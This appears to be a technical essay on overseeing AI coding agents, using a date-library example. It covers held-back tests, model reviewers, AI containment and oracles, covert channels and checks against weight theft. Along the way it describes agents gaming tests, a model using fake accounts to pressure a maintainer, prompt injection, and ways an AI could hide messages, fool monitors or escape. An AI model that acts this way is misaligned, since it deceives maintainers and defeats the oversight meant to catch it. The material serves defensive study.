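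Suppose the agent's patch treats every fourth year as a leap year. It correctly accepts 29 February 2024 and rejects 29 February 2023. But it also accepts 29 February 1900, which never existed, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Between the years 1 and 9999, the patch is wrong about 75 dates. A random test that picks a year in that range, a month, and a day from 1 to 31 has 3,719,628 possible inputs, so it has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the error. A thousand such tests would have only about a 2% chance.

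In this case the maintainers can test all 3.7 million combinations by computer and compare the results with a trusted calendar. That comes close to a proof, but only if the code depends on nothing except the date it receives. A hostile patch could pass the tests but behave differently on a certain day, or on a machine that holds publishing credentials.

Tests can also miss a patch's other effects. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with injected bug reports, the undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, as judged by tests, and carried out the attacker's goal in 97.0% of cases. If both figures describe the same runs, then in at least 58.2% of them (61.2 + 97.0 − 100) the agent's fix passed the tests even though the agent had also created or deleted a file for the attacker.

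An agent that can read the tests can write code that works only for the cases they cover. In the date library, for example, it could add a special case for 29 February 2024. It may do this without hostile intent, because its task was to pass the tests. The maintainers should therefore withhold some tests from the agent, including tests of dates such as 29 February 1900 and 2000, and not rely on the tests it wrote for its own patch.

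Even when the tests are held back, a patch that runs in the same process as them can read the expected answers or alter the test program. It is safer to run the library in a sandbox, send it one date at a time, and compare the replies in a separate program that the patch can't reach.

Test results also leak information about the hidden tests. An agent that sees a message such as "29 February 1900 should fail" learns which case to add. A bare pass or fail reveals at most one bit per attempt, but an agent with many attempts can still succeed by luck. If each wrong patch has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. The maintainers can limit the number of attempts or change the hidden tests between them.

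### A model as the reviewer

Some harmful patches pass every test but look suspicious to a reader, and a model can read far more patches than a person can. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a job in GitHub Agentic Workflows that checks an agent's requests before any take effect. In this job, a model receives the workflow's instructions, the agent's requests and the patch. It answers yes or no for each of three threats (prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code) and gives its reasons. A single "yes" blocks all the requests, as does a failed scan.

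This means the reviewing model can only reject patches. An attacker who fools it gets the patch to the next check, where it would have gone without a scan. The remaining danger is that maintainers see a clean result and read the patch less carefully.

By default, the reviewer uses the same AI engine as the agent, so it is likely to miss the same problems. An injection that works on one may also work on the other. If the model is hostile, the reviewer may share its goal. Maintainers can choose a different engine and add ordinary scanning tools, such as one that searches for passwords.

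The program that reads the verdict needs checking too. An example in an April 2026 version of GitHub's documentation uses the safety model Llama Guard to judge the agent's requests and continues if the reply contains "safe". Llama Guard labels dangerous content "unsafe", which also contains "safe", so the example would let it through. Comparing the whole verdict with a fixed list would prevent this.

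Models are also inconsistent reviewers when only a prompt governs them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each to judge 150 cases five times. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. One model took the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted all of them. Even on settings meant to minimise randomness, a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

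Jing's alternative uses ordinary code to apply fixed rules and runs whatever they permit in a sandbox. This reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%; without the sandbox, the rate was 30.8%. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

### People as reviewers

A project could send those refusals to a human reviewer, but nearly all of them would be false alarms. If one request in a thousand were malicious, a screen that stopped 11.1% of harmless requests would produce about 111 false alarms for each malicious request. A reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row learns to expect the next one to be harmless too. An attacker can make this approval fatigue worse by causing more requests.

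Even good designs require a lot of human attention. The SPIDES browser agent averages 1.84 approvals per task, so fifty tasks a week would require about 92 decisions. Maintainers should let ordinary code make whatever decisions it can, as the patch policy does for file types and imports, and save their attention for decisions such as whether to merge.

The system then has to act on exactly what the person approved. In Jing's first version, an agent could get one file approved and swap in another before execution. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact bytes of the file. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals, until Jing made each approval valid only once. Jing found both faults by running attacks against the system, not by reviewing its design. For the date library, an approval should specify the commit's hash and expire if the agent adds another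 commit.

### Pressure on a maintainer

Whoever wants the patch accepted can also deceive reviewers or wear them down. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code merged during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, its fake accounts made one author's opinion look like that of several independent people.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs that Anthropic reviewed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

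Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a model's explanation of its own patch, or on its answer to whether the patch is harmful.

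The date library's maintainers could count only approvals from people they already know, however many strangers support a change. They could also set the requirements for a merge in advance, so that deadlines and complaints don't affect the decision. They should then reject any patch that fails a hidden test, whoever argues for it.

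## Software supply-chain isolation compared with proposals for containing AI

After the date library's maintainers merge the leap-day patch, a build system turns the source code into a package that people install. If an attacker alters the package at that stage, the patch review won't have caught it. Supply-chain security protects software between the people who write it and the people who run it, and its engineers have decades of experience with tools and machines they can't fully trust.

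Researchers worried about very capable AI have worked on the similar problem of confining such a system while still getting useful answers from it. Both fields use much the same isolation methods, but the strongest supply-chain checks depend on a property that a model's patch doesn't have.

### What a build platform isolates

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard built largely around provenance, the record of where a package came from and how it was made. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

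| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | The package has provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted platform builds the package and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

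From Level 2 upwards, a hosted platform builds the package, so neither a maintainer nor someone who has stolen the maintainer's credentials can quietly add something on a laptop just before publishing. In the attack on the software company Codecov, for example, an intruder used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where users would download it. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected build.

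Level 3 requires the platform to stop one build from influencing another, even within the same project. The poisoned cache suspected in the Cline attack would have broken this rule.

Level 3 also keeps signing keys away from the build steps. Otherwise, code from the latest patch could run during the build and sign false provenance for any package.

SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that these requirements apply to every system that supplies information for the provenance. If the date library's agent built the release on a machine that wrote its own provenance, that machine would have to meet them too. It is simpler to keep the agent away from the provenance.

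### Attestations, hermetic builds and reproducible builds

SLSA recommends storing provenance as an in-toto attestation. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable claim about particular files, and in-toto is a framework that defines a common format for such claims. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* ties each claim to its files by their hashes. In simplified form, an attestation for the date library might contain:

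```
subject:        dates-2.4.1.tar.gz, hash 9b1c...
predicate type: build provenance
predicate:      built by the hosted platform from commit 4e07...
signature:      made with the platform's key
```

A user's software can hash the downloaded package, check the signature, and compare the platform and commit with the ones it expects. If anyone has changed the package since the build, the hash won't match.

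A hermetic build controls what goes into the package. An early version of SLSA defined it as a build that declares every step, source and dependency in advance, using references that can't change, and runs its steps without network access. If the date library's build downloads "the latest version" of a packaging tool, it isn't hermetic, because the latest version could be a different program next week. The old Level 4 required hermetic builds, but the current Build Track has no equivalent level. A Level 3 build may therefore download things nobody declared, and its provenance lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis.

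According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the package bit for bit. A hermetic build can fail this test by writing the current time into the package.

SLSA calls a build "verified reproducible" when two or more independent platforms have confirmed the result. An attacker who tampers with the build on only one of them will cause a mismatch. The Apache Software Foundation requires projects that build and sign releases on automated servers to have each release independently rebuilt. An attacker could still take over all the platforms through a flaw in software they share. Rebuilding also doesn't detect malicious source code or dependencies, because every platform will produce the same result from them.

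### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilding usually relies on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how a compiler could add malicious code that appears in no source file.

The C compiler is written in C, so programmers need an existing compiler to build each new version. As a result, a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson gives a harmless example, in which programmers want the compiler to recognise `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab. At first the source has to include the character's number, 11. After one compilation, the programmers can replace the number with `\v`, because the compiled program now contains the number and will insert it into the next version.

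Thompson used the same effect for an attack. He changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make that program accept an extra password. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could remove both changes from the source. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source got another compromised compiler.

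Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. Reproducible builds don't solve this problem by themselves, because two independent platforms that use the same compromised compiler can produce the same compromised package.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect this attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted to a mailing list in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code, and T a second compiler. If c(s, X) means the result of compiling s with X, the tester computes:

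```
Stage 1:  B = c(s, T)
Stage 2:  C = c(s, B)
```

The tester then checks whether C is identical to A, bit for bit.

B and A will normally contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if s is the source of A, the two should behave identically, so compiling s with either should give the same output. The tester has already checked that A reproduces itself, c(s, A) = A, so C should also equal A. If A contains a hidden change that s doesn't, neither B nor C will contain it, and the comparison will fail. A can't interfere, because neither stage runs it.

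The test works only if the compiler described by s always gives the same output for the same input, T interprets s as intended, and T doesn't contain the same hidden change. T can otherwise be slow, faulty or even malicious, provided this doesn't affect the result.

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger compiler gcc as T. The first comparison failed because of two innocent faults that had caused no visible trouble. A bug made tcc mishandle certain numbers, and tcc also stored 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes. After Wheeler corrected both faults, the files matched.

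Wheeler had good reason to think this copy of tcc was clean, so the experiment showed that a clean compiler can pass but did not show that a compromised one would fail. The two sides of the comparison were also not fully independent, because Wheeler had used gcc to build the first version of tcc. If gcc had contained a self-copying change aimed at tcc, both sides would have inherited it and still matched.

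A match establishes that s accurately describes A, which makes it worthwhile to read s. The source itself may still contain a backdoor.

### Boxes and oracles

"Containment" can mean confining an AI model or restricting people's access to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines containment as largely information security measures that control access to the model, but also includes confining a model that acts as an agent. The older research proposals concentrate on confining the AI.

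*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines "oracle AI", which affects the world only by answering questions, and finds that even such a limited system is hard to control. A perfect box would still let the answers out, and a capable AI might use them to persuade, bribe or blackmail someone into releasing it.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat containment as a security engineering problem. They assume an adversary of human ability or above whose goals are to gain resources, copy itself and avoid detection. Such an AI might falsify its own safety tests or hide copies of itself in a device's built-in software. They regard containment as a temporary measure for testing the AI while developers make it safe.

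Babcock and colleagues distinguish three levels of containment by how much they hinder research:

- **Light containment** uses convenient tools such as sandboxes, firewalls and virtual machines.
- **Medium containment** accepts modest costs, for example to stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
- **Heavy containment** is meant to hold a superintelligent AI. One example limits it to a few yes-or-no answers, which a secure process shuffles before anyone sees them.

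They expected researchers in a competitive field to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They found that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, so they recommended several layers of different kinds to keep one flaw from compromising the whole system. Tripwires, which shut the AI down if they detect suspicious behaviour, should sit where the AI can't disable or study them. Developers who see too many false alarms may switch the tripwires off.

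### Two restricted oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box and an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that the oracle would choose such an answer if escape brought the highest reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a fixed list of answers that people consider safe, much like a typed handoff. Answers that are safe individually may still be dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers (10 bits). They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but each might supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts, so that they can check and reward each part before asking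 for the next. The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its current answer, or it might plan a harmful sequence.

Their counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. The rest of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. If F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, one suitable reward is

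R = −I × (F − o)².

The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its prediction. It gains nothing from persuading readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, a published prediction affected the outcome:

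profit = 0.7 × (profit without a prediction) + 0.6 × prediction.

A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earns 7.8 if the oracle publishes a 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to publish 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The experiment confirms that the reward works as intended in a simple case, although such a small network could not have tried to manipulate anyone.

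The method works only for questions that an automatic process can score. After hiding an answer, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answers go unread only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so people don't have to give up any real answers.

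A fixed list of answers limits what the oracle can convey in a single answer, whatever the oracle's goals are. The counterfactual design is safe only if the oracle pursues the reward its designers set, because a hostile model with some other goal could give up the reward and write whatever might persuade a reader.

AI control is a more recent research programme on how to use capable models safely even if they are trying to undermine the safeguards around them.

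| Approach | Assumed adversary | What is isolated | What may leave | How people check it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA Build Level 3 | Someone who tampers with a build or package | Builds from one another, and the signing key from the build steps | A package with signed provenance | Verify the signature, platform and source | Malicious source code |
| Verified reproducible build | Someone who controls one build platform | The platforms from one another | A package | Rebuild it elsewhere and compare every bit | Malicious source code, and flaws the platforms share |
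| Diverse double-compiling | Someone who has altered a compiler | The test from the suspect compiler | A compiler | Rebuild it using a different compiler and compare every bit | Malicious source code, and changes hidden in both compilers |
| Containment by Babcock and colleagues | An AI that wants to escape and may be smarter than people | The AI from the network, its monitors and details of its container | Results, or only a few yes-or-no answers | Tripwires and trained staff | Unknown flaws, hidden messages and persuasion |
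| Low-bandwidth oracle | A superintelligent AI that seeks reward for its current answer | The AI from everything except its answer | One item from a fixed list | Vet the list, then compare the answer with events | False answers and dangerous combinations |
| Counterfactual oracle | A superintelligent AI that seeks reward for its current answer | The AI's reward from people's reactions | An answer of any length | Automatically score the answers nobody reads | An AI with some other goal, and faults in the scoring |

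### Shared methods

Both fields try to isolate successive runs from each other. Level 3 does this to stop one build from poisoning another, and the AI proposals do it to stop an AI from learning about its guards or spreading a plan over several answers. A disposable environment without a shared cache helps with all three problems.

Both also protect the checking mechanism from the component being checked. A build step can't read the signing key, and the contained AI shouldn't be able to alter its tripwires.

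Babcock and colleagues also wanted to hide details of the container from the AI. They thought this was more feasible than keeping secrets in ordinary software, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. Hiding those details is much less realistic now that developers train models on a large part of the public internet, including the manuals for common sandboxes. A coding agent also needs many of those manuals to do its work.

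### A patch has nothing to match

With a reproducible build, the source, environment and instructions determine the package completely. The platform has only one acceptable output, so it can't add any information of its own (log₂ 1 = 0 bits) without causing a mismatch. A simple comparison is therefore enough to detect such an addition, and the person comparing doesn't need to understand the package.

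A model's patch is new source code, and the maintainers have no correct version to compare it with. They would learn little from a mismatch between the patches from two runs of the agent, because two honest runs might fix the leap-day bug differently. If they could replay the run exactly and got the same patch, they would know that nobody had altered it afterwards, but they still wouldn't know that it was safe, because a hostile model would produce the same backdoor both times.

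Some parts of the agent's work have a fixed result, such as compiled files and automatically formatted code, so the maintainers can recreate these and ignore the agent's copies. For the new code, they have to specify something other than the exact text, such as a theorem the code must satisfy.

### Good provenance for a bad patch

If a package's maintainers merged a backdoor, a SLSA Level 3 platform would build it in isolation and sign accurate provenance for it. Every check on the package would pass. SLSA doesn't assess code quality or address producers who make malicious software on purpose.

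Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. This is closer to the problem of an agent's patch. In one of the attacks that SLSA lists, a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap used access to the code to redirect money to themself. Review by a second person could have caught the change. An untrusted model is in much the same position as that contractor, except that legal trouble and job loss don't directly threaten it. Level 2 is partly meant to deter people who face those risks.

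Provenance can still help after an incident. If the project also recorded which model wrote each patch and which bug report the model was given, maintainers who later discovered a malicious report could find every release it might have affected.

### Second opinions from similar models

Since the maintainers can't rebuild the patch, they might ask another model to review it. In Wheeler's method, a second compiler is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's hidden changes. Similarly, a reviewing model may share the agent's weaknesses, even if it comes from another company. Churilov's models all invented some of the same package names, which suggests this kind of overlap. Developers train many models on similar text, and some models learn from the output of others.

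Suppose two models each miss 10% of backdoors. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. If p is the chance that each one misses a backdoor and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model errs with probability p = 0.1 and their errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, both err 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If the models always make the same errors, the figure is 10% and the second review adds nothing. Two hostile models could also coordinate their failures, like the two oracles that each supply half of a message.

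An oversight is also harder to notice in a review than in a compiler test. Innocent compiler faults tend to cause a mismatch that somebody investigates, as happened with tcc. When a model misses a backdoor, its verdict is the same as it would be for a clean patch.

The maintainers could estimate the correlation by planting known flaws in test patches and counting how often both models miss them. This would measure unintentional errors reasonably well. But a hostile reviewer might recognise the planted flaws and report them, then approve a real backdoor.

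## How much hidden information an accepted output can carry

A patch can pass every test and review and still carry a hidden message. If the date library's agent has two equally good names for a variable, it can use its choice to send one bit to an accomplice, who can read the patch because the project publishes it publicly. Tests and reviews don't catch this because both versions of the patch are correct.

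### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the program can't read anything it shouldn't, it might pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

The obvious ways for the program to leak data are to save it in a file, send it in a message, or retain it until the program's owner next runs it. A disposable environment prevents the last of these. Routes that exist for another purpose are harder to close. For instance, the program's owner has to receive a bill, and the amount can encode data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reaching zero would take much more work. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer,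 and another program on the same machine can observe the slowdown.

Security engineers distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, such as a file or the lock that shows a file is in use. In a timing channel, the time or duration of an event carries the information.

Total isolation would prevent every leak, but the program couldn't call any other program, even the operating system. Lampson's alternative was "masking", in which the customer decides everything that goes into these channels. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down to match a set schedule. Adding random noise is not enough, because a sender can still get a message through by sending it more slowly. Where masking is too burdensome, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage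 and limiting the channel's capacity.

A coding agent is harder to confine than Lampson's program because a useful patch contains many choices that nobody can fix in advance, while a bill can be a single number.

### Counting free choices

If an output involves n independent choices, each among k equally acceptable options, it has kⁿ possible versions and can carry at most

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits.

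If each line of a 300-line patch offers a choice between two equally good wordings, the patch can carry 300 bits, more than a 256-bit encryption key. These bits are in addition to anything the output's declared fields carry.

The order of a list is another free choice. Ten items have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so their order can carry log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. If a trusted program sorts the list, only one order is possible and it carries no information.

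Suppose the agent's new test file contains a list of ten leap days. Sorting the list removes the 21.8 bits that their order could carry, but the agent also chose which dates to include. There are 2,424 leap days between the years 1 and 9999, so a sorted list of ten can still carry about 91 bits. A trusted program could pick the dates instead, but it might miss an awkward date that the agent had good reason to test.

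If the agent can choose the minute of the hour in which its reply appears, the timing carries another log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits.

These figures are maximums. To read a hidden message, an accomplice has to see the output and know which alternatives the agent had, and an honest agent sends no message.

### Failures, refusals and retries

A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, but this rises to two if the model can also refuse or run out of time and the recipient can tell all four outcomes apart.

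Retries further increase the amount of hidden information an accepted output can carry. Suppose a trusted program rejects invalid answers, allows three retries and reports how many attempts the model needed. The model can answer yes or no on any of four attempts, or fail all four times, so there are nine possible outcomes, or about 3.2 bits. If the program hides the number of attempts and reports every failure in the same way, only three outcomes remain (1.6 bits). The program also has to keep the attempts out of any public log.

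Programs can also pass hidden information through an operating system's error messages, such as the error that appears when a shared table is full. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for US government evaluations, suggests adding a delay before these errors. Legitimate programs rarely encounter them, so the delay slows the channel with little effect on other work.

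No filter can block all hidden information, because an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message (Metere, 2026, *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*).

### The US Defense Department's thresholds

The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, which it adopted as a standard in 1985, accepted that some covert channels would remain. They recommended different treatment according to a channel's maximum rate:

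| Bits per second | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Accept the channel |
| 0.1 to 1 | Remove it where possible, and otherwise be able to audit its use |
| Above 1 | Remove it or slow it to 1 bit per second where possible, and be able to audit its use |
| Above 100 | Treat it as out of place in a secure system |

The highest figure was roughly the speed of an old computer terminal. The National Computer Security Center admits that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1, and gives two examples in which the right limit depends on the secret.

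In the first example, a computer holds 10,000 secret satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the highest threshold, would leak at most 18 images in an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide considers this threat negligible. In the second example, a computer uses 64-bit encryption keys that each last eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

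An agent that sends one handoff per run has no steady rate, so its designer should count bits per run. If each run can carry C bits, R runs can carry at most R × C bits. At 21.8 bits per run, twelve runs are enough to carry a 256-bit key, provided the agent can read the key in every run. On a public project, strangers may be able to start that many runs.

### What each defence costs

Designers can remove free choices, or limit how often the model gets to make them:

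| Defence | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical form, where trusted code converts equivalent versions into one | Spacing, invisible characters and the order of named fields | Little, unless a difference had a meaning that the code didn't recognise |
| Fixed order | The order of lists | The model can't rank items by importance |
| Fixed timing | When an output appears | Urgent results wait, and the system may have to send filler when it has no results |
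| Fewer free choices | Wording and optional details | The recipient loses explanations that might have helped |
| Rate limit | The total over a day or a run | Honest work waits once the allowance is used up |
| Rewriting by a trusted model | Wording and sentence structure | Facts may change, and code may stop working |

The date library can get some of these benefits with little effort by using an automatic formatter, which gives the patch standard spacing and is useful even if the agent is honest. But giving every variable a standard name such as `v1` would make the code much harder to review, so the project would lose more security than it gained.

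Metere's design combines most of these defences in a monitor that every outgoing message must pass through. The monitor first puts the text in canonical form. Later stages look for secrets, standardise or rephrase the wording, and control when the message leaves. The stages that lose no information take effect from the first day, while the others at first only record what they would have done, so that operators can find false alarms before the monitor starts changing or blocking honest messages.

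Even converting output to a canonical form can damage it. Replacing every Cyrillic "о" with the identical-looking Latin "o" would remove one way to hide information, but it would also corrupt the date library's Russian month names.

Metere notes that random delays only reduce the capacity of a timing channel, while releasing messages on a fixed schedule removes the information in the gaps between them. Each destination also has an allowance of suspicious bits that refills at a set rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The allowance limits only what the monitor's scanner detects. A stricter system could count every possible version of a message against the allowance, but ordinary prose would then use it up almost immediately.

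Metere tested the monitor against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images, sound and the timing or size of messages. The monitor reduced the measured capacity to zero for all but one, the average brightness of a series of images, which it could limit but not remove without ruining the pictures. These results don't cover hiding methods that Metere didn't try. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the design lets messages through without rephrasing, although holding them back would be safer.

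### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Rewriting every message is expensive and changes text with no hidden message, so an operator might rewrite only the messages that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured how much protection this gives up. They hid short messages in copies of ordinary replies from two small language models, using token choice, synonym choice or invisible characters. Another small model then rewrote the text, except that a simple filter removed the invisible characters.

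The main comparison used 104 replies, each in a clean version and three versions with hidden messages. A defence succeeded if the intended receiver could no longer recover the complete message:

| Out of 104 | Always intervene | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
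| Clean replies changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting worked well, but the cautious detector, which was set to limit false alarms, rarely triggered it for synonym messages. The sensitive detector caused a third of the honest replies to be changed and still let 32 synonym messages through. If the exact wording of a reply doesn't matter, always rewriting it protects much better.

The synonym messages were only one to four bits long, so these tests provide little evidence about long secrets. Some information may also have got through even when the complete message wasn't recovered. In a smaller test, an attacker who could switch between hiding methods recovered 19 bits in the final round, compared with 10 for one who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant after Dimgba and Williams corrected for the number of comparisons.

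The effect of rewriting on honest text is also uncertain. The rewritten replies scored about 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, but the model that rewrote them also produced the scores. A high score doesn't show that every fact survived, and Dimgba and Williams warn that the score can't verify code. The maintainers would have to rerun all the tests on the agent's patch after any rewriting.

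### Recomputing the model's output

A verifier can sometimes check how a model's words were chosen without changing them. The server running the model uses pseudo-random numbers to pick each token from the model's probabilities. A starting value called a seed determines these numbers, so anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should get nearly the same reply.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to limit the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They assume an attacker controls an AI company's server and hides the weights in replies to users.

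A tamper-evident log records each prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample. It feeds each prompt and logged reply into a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. It then uses the seed to work out which token the original server should have picked at each one. The verification server doesn't generate the replies again, because one different token would change everything after it. Processing existing text in a single pass is also typically several times faster than generating it.

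The match isn't perfect, because computers round their results. This means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a server can add numbers in a different order depending on its workload. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper on the checking method, found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, there were usually only two or three alternatives.

The verifier therefore has to accept a small set of tokens at some positions. If Aₜ is the number of acceptable tokens at position t, an attacker whose reply passes the check can send at most

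log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ Aₙ bits.

A position with only one acceptable token can't carry hidden information. For example, a 1,000-token reply with two acceptable tokens at 20 positions, and one everywhere else, can carry 20 bits. If the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and nobody checks its choices, a reply of the same length can carry 17,000 bits.

The bound Rinberg and colleagues measured is looser because some honest tokens fail the check. If a failed token is among the model's few most likely choices, they count only the bits needed to pick from that short list. Otherwise, they count the bits needed to pick from the model's entire vocabulary.

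On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%).

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't alter the verifier or the log, predict which replies the verifier will sample, or use timing or other side channels. It also assumes that every outgoing message belongs to a recorded prompt. The method detects suspicious replies but stops them only if the company holds each reply until it passes.

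The check also doesn't protect against a hostile model on an honest server. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which revealing information is the model's intended behaviour. If training has taught the model to hide messages in its replies, the trusted copy will do the same and the check will pass.

Later work has found that the protection is weaker in some conditions. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) shows that an attacker who also chooses the prompts can double the remaining capacity, which reduces the slowdown from about 200 times to 100. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that a thief can also compress the weights first, leaving fewer bits to send out.

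The total amount of hidden information depends as much on the number of tokens as on the rate per token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips producing 2,000 tokens each per second could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The paper suggests making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which would let the verifier accept only one token at each position. DeepSeek has released software for this, apparently with little loss of speed.

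Stealing a small secret takes far less traffic than stealing a whole model. At 0.1 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into 2,560 tokens, or a few pages of text. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that the verifier can repeat after every reply without false alarms building up. Some attacks that sent a few hundredths of a bit per token still went undetected for 250 replies. The paper concludes that such rates may be too low for stealing a whole model but still allow the theft of small secrets.

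### Leaking and steering

A capacity limit strongly protects a long random secret. Leaking a 256-bit key takes 256 bits. If an accomplice has received only 20 bits, the chance of guessing the key in one try is at most 1 in 2²³⁶, however the model chose those 20 bits.

Short secrets get much less protection. A four-digit code has 13.3 bits, so the order of a ten-item list is more than enough to reveal it. Whether a company is planning redundancies is a single bit, which an agent can reveal through its choice of actions. FIDES doesn't prevent implicit flows of this kind.

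A model can also do harm by steering, which means influencing what the recipient does. One bit is enough to approve a malicious release. If the recipient accepts any of N possible outputs, a single output can leak at most log₂ N bits, but the possible harm from steering depends on the worst of those N outputs. Removing half of them cuts the maximum leak by one bit but makes steering less dangerous only if the most harmful outputs are among those removed.

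The defences against hidden messages are weak against steering. If the agent recommends a malicious package in its reply to the stranger, a trusted model that rewrites the reply faithfully will keep the recommendation. Sorting and fixed timing won't affect it either. Dimgba and Williams point out that hidden instructions in a model's input can likewise succeed by changing the model's behaviour, without anyone decoding a message. Their tests of message recovery don't measure such changes in behaviour.

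Lampson also noted that a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Maintainers who discover a harmful merge can reverse it, although some users may already have installed the release. But maintainers may never learn that a key has leaked, so they can't count on replacing it in time.

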